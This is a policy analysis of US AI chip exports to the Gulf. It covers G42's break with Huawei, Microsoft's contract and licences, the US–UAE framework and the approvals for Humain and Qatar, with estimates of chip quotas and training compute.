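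The most detailed evidence that G42 kept the promise comes from the CSIS researchers' visit in late 2024. A G42 representative told them that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though another admitted that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and thrown away.

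Both companies wanted the researchers to believe this, and the researchers did not watch the removal. They toured one 21-megawatt data centre built for Microsoft, from which they could learn little about what remained in G42's other buildings. The UAE government paid the travel costs of some of the delegation, while the research organisation RAND paid for its own participants. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, also told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties to China.

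The removal probably happened. Microsoft's staff regularly visited the buildings, and keeping some ageing servers would have put G42's whole supply of American chips at risk. But no outside inspector has published before-and-after counts of the equipment.

The condition applied only to G42. The UAE's telecoms networks ran on Huawei hardware when Microsoft signed, and American officials said only that the Emirati government had signalled a willingness to replace it. In February 2024, two months after Xiao's announcement, the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, the text of which also mentions data centres. CSIS lists e& as owning 40% of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that was building Microsoft's data centres. One senior Emirati official told the researchers that the break with China had to happen in "that isolated part of our economy"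 where the UAE works with the United States on sensitive technology. Another said that policymakers would find a complete break "anathema".

How much the wider network matters depends on the threat. If Microsoft encrypts data before it leaves the data centre, an attacker who compromises the telecoms network should not be able to read it, but could still see who is communicating with the data centre and how much, or cut the connection. Huawei servers inside the data centre would be a much greater risk because they could handle the data unencrypted. The condition therefore dealt with the more serious risk first, and left Huawei with a large business and many contacts in the country.

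#### What Huawei may already have received

Removing equipment cannot recover anything G42 had already passed on. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei. According to Middle East Eye's account, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software for optimising missile flight, and China used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times's sources did not establish whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would benefit, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

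The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, called the report unconfirmed. The foundation still argued in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the US government should review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, possibly by revoking existing licences.

If the report is right, the transfer happened before G42 made any of its promises, so it is not evidence that G42 broke them. It does make the Huawei condition look too narrow. A ban on Huawei servers protects against equipment that might spy on G42, but in this case G42 would have been sending software out. The reported duty to ask permission before sharing technology is more relevant, but it covers sharing with governments and militaries, and Huawei is a company. If the duty applies to Microsoft's technology, as CSIS understood it,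 software G42 wrote itself might not be covered. The Biden administration would also have had this intelligence when it encouraged Microsoft to invest, which suggests that it either discounted the report or thought G42 would be less dangerous as a partner than as a Huawei customer.

### Objections in Congress

The House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party was investigating G42 before Microsoft invested. In January 2024 its chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) accused Xiao of running or having ties to a network of companies that supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses. G42 "categorically" denied any connection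 to the Chinese government or its military industry.

Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, on 10 July. In their letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), they accepted that Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology in the first phase. They objected mainly to the second, which they said would need "significantly more robust" safeguards. They asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China's Communist Party, government and army before G42 received any technology, services or research. They also wanted Congress to help set general rules for exporting chips and model weights. At the time, no US regulation restricted the export of model weights. As a reason for caution, they cited the UAE president's discussion of AI cooperation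 in Beijing at the end of May.

The committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) said the deal could be very good for America if the details were right. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the committee, had already said he had complete confidence in the administration's checks, but some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever fully separate from China.

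Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the National Security Council and the Commerce Department and that US national security would remain a principal priority. A spokesperson for the council said that the administration had been in regular contact with Congress and that Sullivan looked forward to continuing this. In the statements reported by Bloomberg and by Alper and Bing (2024) of Reuters, neither said whether the lawmakers would get their assessment.

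Two weeks earlier, the White House technology adviser, Tarun Chhabra, had made a fuller case for the deal. He called it a positive development because it pushed out Huawei, as Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment in UAE AI*. He argued that Washington wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence, so it was worth encouraging Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei. This is a good argument for the first phase, in which Microsoft kept control of the technology, but it does not address the lawmakers' worry about what G42 might do with its own chips and model weights.

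### The chips Microsoft was allowed to ship

Later in 2024, the Biden administration let Microsoft send advanced chips to the UAE, but to a facility that Microsoft itself ran (GZERO Media, 2024). Microsoft reported in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country, using a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, in the form of GB300s, a much newer model.

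The A100 dates from 2020 and has a little under a third of the total processing performance of an H100, so these figures sound larger than they are. Microsoft does not explain its conversion, but by total processing performance the first batch equals about 6,800 H100s, the second about 19,000 and the two together about 26,000. If all the chips were in one place and did nothing else, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little under four months. But Microsoft says it uses them to give customers in the UAE access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own. CSIS estimates that the three data centres G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft had room for nearly 100,000 H100s, so the chips under these licences would fill about a quarter of the space.

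Microsoft says it won the first licences largely because it worked to meet their "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions". It says the second set came with updated and stringent safeguards, but it does not list the conditions or the safeguards. According to G42 documents that the CSIS researchers saw, the licence requirements included inspections, record-keeping, security monitoring, restrictions on dealing with blacklisted organisations, and a duty to notify BIS of any failure to comply. The researchers thought many of G42's controls were standard for commercial data centres and could not tell whether they would stop a determined state.

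### What Microsoft can enforce, and what needs Washington

The contract gave Microsoft some powers that the US government lacked in 2024. If G42 had rented computing power to a Chinese-owned company in Abu Dhabi, the US government would have had no violation to punish unless a licence condition forbade the rental, because BIS did not then treat remote access as an export. Microsoft could have claimed a penalty if the customer was training AI models on its technology. The reported ban on surveillance also goes beyond the main purpose of the chip controls, which was to keep the technology from China. Microsoft could also act more quickly than through arbitration by restricting Azure, on which G42 runs much of its business.

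Smith's seat on G42's board gives Microsoft only limited additional influence. He can ask about G42's plans and may hear early about a new Chinese partner, but the other directors can outvote him, and as a director he would normally owe loyalty to G42 rather than Microsoft.

Microsoft has no contract with Lunate or e&, and can do little if G42's owners move a Chinese business to a sister company. The US government, by contrast, can refuse chips to any buyer in the UAE, whichever American company is selling, and can use intelligence that Microsoft will never see. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which is a far greater threat to an AI business than a fine, though the State Department's warnings in 2023 show how reluctant officials may be to list a friendly country's national champion.

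Microsoft may also not want to enforce its rights. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029, including the G42 investment, and needs the Emirati government's goodwill to do so. An arbitration claim against G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, would put that goodwill at risk. Microsoft could settle a small breach quietly or avoid looking closely for one.

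Export licences partly correct this. Microsoft is the exporter, so if G42 causes it to break a licence condition, Microsoft may face penalties and lose future licences, which gives it a strong reason to enforce its contract. The contract is likely to work best where its terms overlap with the licence, such as on keeping Chinese companies away from the chips. If the surveillance ban exists only in the contract, enforcement depends on Microsoft's willingness to confront G42 over work that the Emirati state may well have ordered.

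Signing the contract also did not settle G42's own access to chips. The export licences Washington approved for the UAE in October 2025 covered only American companies, and G42 was still trying to persuade the Commerce Department that it could safely own chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 won approval for some chips the following month. It has since gone beyond what it promised Microsoft. It is piloting a system to show US officials who uses its chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, and has reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies.

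## Binding a government: the US–UAE framework of May 2025

Microsoft's contract gave it no power over G42's sister companies or the Emirati telecoms networks that ran on Huawei equipment, but the UAE government has power over both. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

The *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a joint statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, has four short paragraphs. The United States agrees to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", beginning with a 1-gigawatt (GW) data centre inside a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The project is to meet "robust US security standards", which the statement does not define. The two governments also promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set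 up a working group within 30 days to carry out the framework and monitor progress.

Other announcements from the visit contain bigger promises. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the two countries signed an AI agreement under which the UAE will invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE also committed to bringing its national security regulations closer to America's and preventing the diversion of US technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that G42 will build the campus and American companies will help run it. Only US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers will get the computing power, and the two governments will work together on stricter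 know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Only a government can make the promise about regulations. If the UAE had US-style export controls and investment screening, they would apply to Lunate and e& as well as G42, so moving a Chinese business from one company to another would no longer escape the restrictions. But the White House did not specify which Emirati laws would change, or when.

### What the framework commits the governments to

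Neither government has published the text of the agreement that the White House described as signed. The joint statement is a list of intentions. It contains no penalties or procedure for settling disputes, its only deadline is for the working group, and it does not oblige the United States to issue any export licences. An American president can make a binding agreement with another government without the Senate's approval, so the unpublished text could in principle be binding. On the public evidence, though, the framework is a political commitment, like the nuclear suppliers' guidelines but between only two governments.

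The unpublished text probably adds little on security. In June 2025, five people briefed on the campus told Reuters, in a report relayed by The New Arab, that American officials had not yet settled the security conditions for the chips or how to enforce the agreement. Some officials thought the May accord's conditions were not detailed enough, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*. In October, Chavez found that the campus still had no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

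The US–UAE framework was weaker on paper than Microsoft's contract with G42, which let Microsoft claim a penalty in London. It was also much weaker than the 123 agreement on nuclear trade that the two governments signed in 2009, which is public and gives the United States a right to demand its goods back.

### Half a million chips a year

The chip numbers come from press reports of a preliminary deal, which neither government has confirmed as final. The joint statement gives the size of the campus but no chip count. Two people familiar with the draft told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 through at least 2027, and perhaps to 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the UAE. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, later confirmed the general idea,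 saying that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips.

At one point before the trip, the United States planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the whole UAE. The Star reported that some officials felt the United States got too little in return for the increase, especially on China.

The reported quota and the planned campus are on about the same scale, since 500,000 chips a year would fill the campus in five years. Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, estimated that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The 2 kW figure is reasonable. A B200 draws about 1 kW itself, but Nvidia's eight-chip server needs up to 14.3 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip, because it also contains processors, memory and fans. Cooling the building and converting the power add 10% to 20%, for a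 total of 2.0 to 2.1 kW.

A less optimistic estimate, in the online journal Just Security, is that 35,000 of the newer Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre, or 2.9 kW per chip. The campus would then hold about 1.75 million chips and fill up in three and a half years. Chavez expects the first gigawatt to hold only about 100,000 chips, but that would mean 10 kW per chip, and the number fits the first 200 MW much better. At full capacity the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

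G42's fifth would have given it enough chips in a single year to train a model on the scale of the largest of 2025, if it had the expertise and could connect the chips in one place. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of their theoretical speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under two weeks.

The reported quota also has a weakness, because it counts chips rather than computing power. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, reported that G42 could end up with the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. Three years at 100,000 chips a year is 300,000 chips, so each would have to be worth between 3.3 and 5 H100s. This is more than a B200 can do, so the estimate presumably allows for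 later models. Unless officials adjusted the quota, every new generation from Nvidia would raise the computing power the UAE could buy. The draft left the definition of an advanced chip and the security requirements to a later working group.

### Why the first licences took until October

The framework did not change export law, so each sale still needed a licence from BIS, which answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nvidia was still waiting for licences nearly five months after the announcement.

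One reason for the delay was that Lutnick insisted the Emiratis finalise their investments in the United States before he approved the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by investingLive (2025). The delay frustrated Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A White House spokesman replied that Sacks and Lutnick were "working diligently to get deals done", and an Nvidia executive reportedly had no concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*.

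The administration was also divided over security. During Trump's tour of the Gulf, some senior officials were trying to slow the deals, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. They worried that China might get hold of the chips or rent them over the cloud, and some questioned whether such a large site should be built abroad at all. In Congress, John Moolenaar, who had objected to the Microsoft deal, asked for "verifiable guardrails". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and seven colleagues wanted protections for human rights and safeguards to keep the technology from reaching Russia or China.

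Sacks thought the problem was easy to solve with a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify". He pointed out that AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. This is a fair point about theft, since inspectors can count racks of servers, but it does not apply to remote access, which US export rules did not yet cover. Any protection against remote access had to come from licence conditions and contracts that officials still had to write.

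Sacks also argued that American delay would give Huawei the market. Huawei was courting Emirati customers with an offer of a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, an older model, and remote access to better systems in China, but it had made little progress by July. Some Trump officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not compete, and they had the stronger case at the time. The United States could probably have held out for stricter terms without losing the UAE, because a few thousand old chips could not replace half a million new American ones.

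BIS issued the first licences under the framework in early autumn. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Bloomberg reported this in October, but Microsoft dates its own approval to September, so Microsoft's chips may have been part of the same batch. G42 had to wait until November for permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

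A US official told Bloomberg that the approval followed concrete Emirati plans for a matching amount of investment, which suggests that these plans finally secured the licences. The security dispute may explain who received them, because officials could let Oracle install chips in the UAE without first deciding whether to trust G42 with chips of its own.

### Paying for chips with investment

Accounts of the investment condition differ on what the UAE must match. According to the White House, the UAE must match its data centres at home with American ones that are at least as large and powerful. Reuters's sources said that each facility G42 builds in the UAE would require a similar one in the United States. Bloomberg reported a requirement to invest a dollar for every dollar of chips. Under the White House's version, a 5 GW campus would need another 5 GW in the United States. Under Bloomberg's,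 the UAE might be able to count investments unrelated to data centres.

The matching investment looks cheap for the UAE. In March 2025, two months before the framework, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, 500,000 chips would cost $15 billion to $20 billion, so the UAE could match a full year's quota with about a seventh of its average annual pledge. But it had not broken the pledge down into specific projects, so Lutnick's insistence may have produced firm plans sooner, without necessarily adding to the total.

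One argument for matching data centres is security. If the UAE must help to build a gigawatt in America for every gigawatt at home, its share of the world's computing power cannot grow as quickly at America's expense. This partly answers Schumer's complaint that the campus could undermine building AI in the United States. US courts and sanctions could also reach Emirati assets on American soil if the relationship broke down.

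But the investment condition mostly works against the security conditions. A security condition is useful only if the supplier is willing to stop selling when the buyer breaks it. With dollar-for-dollar matching, an official who wants to hold back $1 billion of chips also risks $1 billion of investment, and has to persuade colleagues who count that investment as a success. The UAE may also feel that its investment entitles it to the chips. And when Washington holds up licences over both investment and security, the Emiratis cannot easily tell which problem they need to fix.

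The nuclear suppliers had tried to keep safeguards out of commercial competition. In the UAE deal, the same department negotiated both security and investment, and only the investment terms included a number it could check. Lutnick could see whether the UAE had financed a data centre in Texas, but nobody could yet judge whether it had met the security standards, because officials had not finished writing them.

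Over time, the money could also give the UAE leverage of its own. Chavez warns that American AI companies may come to depend on Gulf finance and then take positions on human rights or chip exports that they would otherwise have avoided. Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, says in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the country is investing in Anthropic and xAI, among others.

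Just Security notes that the November 2025 licence approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a crypto venture founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing does not show that the purchase influenced the licences, but it makes it harder for outsiders to be confident that the decision was based on security.

### The working group and Pax Silica

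The working group that the governments had promised to set up within 30 days first met on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. The co-chairs were Jacob Helberg of the State Department and Mohamed Alsuwaidi, the UAE's minister of investment. Officials from the Commerce, Energy, Defense and Treasury departments also attended.

The United States reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to the State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This is the clearest public wording that makes chip supply under the framework conditional on security. The word "continued" suggests that the UAE must keep complying after the first delivery. But the statement's wording does not specify who must demonstrate compliance, to whom, how often, or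 what happens if they fail to do so. By comparison, paragraph 4 of the nuclear guidelines requires a particular kind of agreement with the IAEA to be in force before the sale.

Both sides praised G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", its system of security rules for American technology, as a gold standard. Al Otaiba had promised the year before that it would involve regular audits and oversight by both governments (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). But the system still covers only one company, and on the state's own regulations the two governments agreed only to "deepen technical exchanges" about export controls and investment screening. The Emirati officials said they wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards while preserving the UAE's "sovereign decision-making", according to The National's *US-UAE AI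 working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). They also asked for more predictable licensing, with good reason after the delays of 2025, and Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reported that the group discussed ways to achieve it.

By then the UAE had also joined Pax Silica, a group of countries the United States assembled to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. It signed the group's declaration, a political commitment with no treaty status or inspectors, in January 2026. At the group's second summit in June, thirty-five countries signed a statement supporting "pro-innovation policy", private research and resilient supply chains. Pax Silica is the nearest thing the Gulf deals have to a club of suppliers and buyers, but its members joined to build AI faster with trusted partners. Their commitments would do little to help a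 government stop a haven from training dangerous models.

In February 2026 G42 proposed its own system for continuously tracking American chips and offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. G42 has an obvious commercial interest, since any system that satisfies Washington also gets the company more chips.

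### The first chips, and a campus under threat

On 8 May 2026, almost a year after Trump's visit, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered" (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). Microsoft already had American AI chips of its own in the country. The ambassador linked the new batch to the campus and to the November 2025 approval (Wccftech, *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*). He did not say how many chips had arrived. Even if G42 had received everything the November approval allowed it to buy, it would have had about a third of the 100,000 chips reported for its first year.

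By that time the UAE was under attack. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April the Iranian military released a video naming the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, as a possible target, with a map of its location near an air base that houses US troops. Critics quoted by The National (2025) had warned the year before that putting so many chips in a conflict-prone region would be a major error and hard to reverse.

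The UAE is now revising the plan, six people familiar with it told Reuters in September (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first gigawatt, which will cost about $30 billion, is expected to go ahead on the original site with better protection. The remaining capacity will probably be spread across the country, with some underground and the most sensitive data perhaps inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

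Spreading out the campus would make it harder to train a single large model there, but not to run models for ordinary users. It would also give auditors more buildings to visit. Some of these might be shared with the Emirati military, which may not welcome American inspectors.

EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported on 26 October that the first 200 MW were still expected to start operating in 2026. Almheiri had written in July that 500 MW would come online this year. At 2 to 2.9 kW per chip, even 200 MW is enough for about 70,000 to 100,000 chips, at least twice as many as the United States authorised for G42 in November 2025.

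## Fixing quantities licence by licence: Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Neither the US nor the UAE confirmed the figure of 500,000 chips a year that Reuters reported for the UAE. The US Commerce Department did name buyers and publish the maximum number of chips for each when it approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, and it did the same when it agreed terms with Qatar a year later.

### Humain's first orders

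Saudi Arabia launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh, and the company began announcing orders at once. NVIDIA said Humain would build up to 500 megawatts (MW) of data centres over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 NVIDIA GB300s. Humain also agreed a $10 billion deal with AMD for another 500 MW, and later a deal with Qualcomm for 200 MW, according to Fortune (2025). Humain and Amazon planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone".

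Humain was to operate the Nvidia sites itself, while Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, would run the AI Zone on its own servers. Saudi officials called the first Nvidia site a sovereign asset for training national models. All the projects needed export licences, and in October 2025 Chavez found no public evidence of one for Humain's first 18,000 chips.

### The US–Saudi partnership

The governments reached their own agreement when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington that November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding on AI, under which the kingdom would get access to American systems and US technology would be protected from foreign influence. The fact sheet described the memorandum in one sentence, and Kelley's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* reported that the White House had no further details when asked.

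The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which may or may not be the same document. The ministers' short *Joint Statement* (2025) lists what the partnership covers, including the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and "high-value investments", and praises Saudi land, energy and location. It mentions "shared security commitments" without naming any, and specifies no number of chips, deadline or procedure for a breach.

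This text contains few, if any, commitments that either side could break. Even the vague US–UAE statement set a deadline for its working group. Governments usually choose a memorandum of understanding when they do not want to be legally bound, although the label alone does not settle whether they are. The unpublished text could contain more, but on the public evidence the conditions on Saudi chips come from export licences.

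### 35,000 chips each

On 19 November, hours after Trump and the crown prince appeared together at an investment forum, the Commerce Department authorised the first official quantities. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this was a combined limit, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) confirmed that it applied to each company.

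The word "equivalent" means the limit is on computing power, unlike the quota reported for the UAE, so a buyer that chooses faster chips gets fewer of them. Nvidia also uses "GB300" for a module that holds two AI chips and an ordinary processor. If Commerce meant modules, the limit is 70,000 chips. Commerce probably meant single chips, since it wrote of "Nvidia Blackwell chips" and Humain counts single chips under the same name.

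A GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 35,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 33 days. So under the cap, both companies could in principle train a model on the scale of the largest of 2025.

The approved quantity was still far below what Humain wanted. Earlier the same day, Humain had announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and Commerce approved about 6% of that. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* explains that the plan included sites in the United States. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair, because chips for those sites need no export licence.

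The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not list. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that officials were still settling at least some details. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions either. A month earlier, Chavez had predicted that the licences would exclude Chinese technology and personnel and require logs, audits and a US right of inspection.

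This secrecy weakens one argument for the deals, because governments elsewhere cannot prepare to meet a standard they have not seen. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, argues that codifying security standards now will encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese, and perhaps it will.

Humain has also said that it will not buy from Huawei. That promise covers one supplier and does not obviously extend to Humain's owners or to Chinese software. Fortune noted that Saudi Arabia has defence technology agreements with China and that the oil company Aramco openly uses Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's. Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain. Running a downloaded Chinese model on American chips is a much smaller risk than renting the chips to a Chinese laboratory, and nothing in the published conditions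 forbids it. But the purchase shows that a named buyer can change owners without any change to its allowance.

### Saudi Arabia in 2026

Some of the promised computing power is now running. On 31 August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system built on AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A day later, Mubasher's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported a second service. The AMD chips presumably count towards the allowance of 35,000, because Commerce authorised "American semiconductors" and used the GB300 only as a unit of measurement. Commerce does not publish how much of the allowance Humain has used.

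American companies are to use much of the next computing capacity. AWS and Humain plan to install up to 150,000 AI chips in the AI Zone, some from Nvidia and some designed by Amazon, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). Separately, Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that AWS was preparing to open an ordinary cloud region in the kingdom before the end of 2026.

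Elon Musk's company xAI plans a site of more than 500 MW with Humain. According to *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, the site's first cluster will use the 18,000 GB300s that Humain ordered in May 2025 and will help train future versions of xAI's Grok models. Saudi officials had described these chips as a sovereign asset for national models, but the chips will be used at least partly to train an American one.

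In October 2026 Humain announced about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, with 84 MW of capacity. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that installation begins this quarter and that larger deployments follow from mid-2027. Of the 84 MW, 50 MW is set aside for an unnamed US customer. If the chips are divided in proportion to power, about 11,000 will be left for everyone else.

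The October order and the first 18,000 chips total 45,000, which exceeds the cap even without AMD's chips. Humain may therefore need a second approval, unless the US customer buys its share under its own licence. Hancock's account from mid-November includes no approval after the original one for 35,000 chips.

Money may limit Humain's chip purchases as much as licences do. Arab News reports that Aramco paid $2.6 billion for its stake in Humain, which values the company at about $5.3 billion. At Jensen Huang's price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion to $24 billion.

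Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4, while the UAE is the first Arab country in A:5 (Ata 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Even American companies need licences to send chips to Saudi Arabia. The November 2026 rule on remote access brought Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries under chip licensing but exempted US-headquartered companies in those countries, provided the exporter reports the sale. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no such exemption for the D:4 countries. Under the same rule, if Humain's cloud business already rents a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-owned companies, it has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

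### Qatar's 300,000

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced its largest official chip quantity for any Gulf state, although the month had seemed a bad time to seek approval. Huang had resigned from Nvidia over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, though he later returned, and members of both parties were pressing Congress to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Hancock reported on 18 November that Gulf governments were worried about slower approvals.

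Under the deal the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. (Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) describes these data centres as American-owned, which is a stricter test. An American company can run a building that belongs to a Qatari fund.)

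The announcement is more specific about security than the one for Humain and G42. It lists requirements on physical access, remote access and KYC checks, and assigns BIS to monitor them, but the requirements themselves remain unpublished. Commerce described them as similar to those in earlier deals in the region, which is the best official indication of what Humain and G42 accepted.

The Qatar deal differs from the Saudi authorisation in two other ways. First, Commerce made the deal with the government of Qatar, so it can hold a state responsible if something goes wrong at any of the data centres. Second, the limit is a number of chips, with no mention of equivalents. A buyer with a fixed number of chips to use by the end of 2028 does best to save some of its allowance for the fastest models, such as those in Nvidia's Rubin series, the successor to Blackwell. Unless the unpublished terms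 correct for this, nobody can work out from the announcement how much computing power QAI will end up with.

### The quantities side by side

In the table, "official" marks a figure from the US government, "company" marks one from a buyer or seller, and "reported" marks one that the press attributed to unnamed people. The rows overlap, so the figures cannot be added up.

| Buyer | Chips | Period | Run by US companies | Published conditions | Instrument |
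|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Company: equivalent of 81,900 A100s | Licences issued by September 2025 | All | Described only in general terms | Export licences and a company contract |
| UAE as a whole | Reported: 500,000 a year | 2025 to at least 2027 | 80% | Undefined US security standards; KYC checks | Draft quota under a government framework |
| G42 | Official: equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | None stated | None stated | Security and reporting requirements, not listed | Commerce authorisation |
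| Humain | Official: equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | None stated | None stated; xAI to use the first 18,000 | Security and reporting requirements, not listed | Commerce authorisation |
| Humain, with Nvidia | Company: up to 600,000, some in the US | Three years from November 2025 | Part | None | Commercial plan |
| AWS and Humain | Company: up to 150,000 | None stated | AWS runs the cloud | None | Commercial plan |
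| Approved buyers in the UAE | Official: no number stated | From July 2026 | Part | Set for each buyer | Approved-entity list |
| QAI | Official: up to 100,000 | Through 2028 | None stated | Physical access, remote access, KYC checks | Deal with Qatar's government |
| US companies in Qatar | Official: up to 200,000 | Through 2028 | All | Physical access, remote access, KYC checks | Deal with Qatar's government |

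The reported UAE quota gives local companies a fifth of the chips, and the Qatar deal gives them a third. Three years of the UAE quota would give G42 300,000 chips, compared with QAI's 100,000, even though the UAE's terms look stricter by share. For anyone worried about a haven, the absolute number matters more, because it determines what a local company could train if it stopped following American rules.

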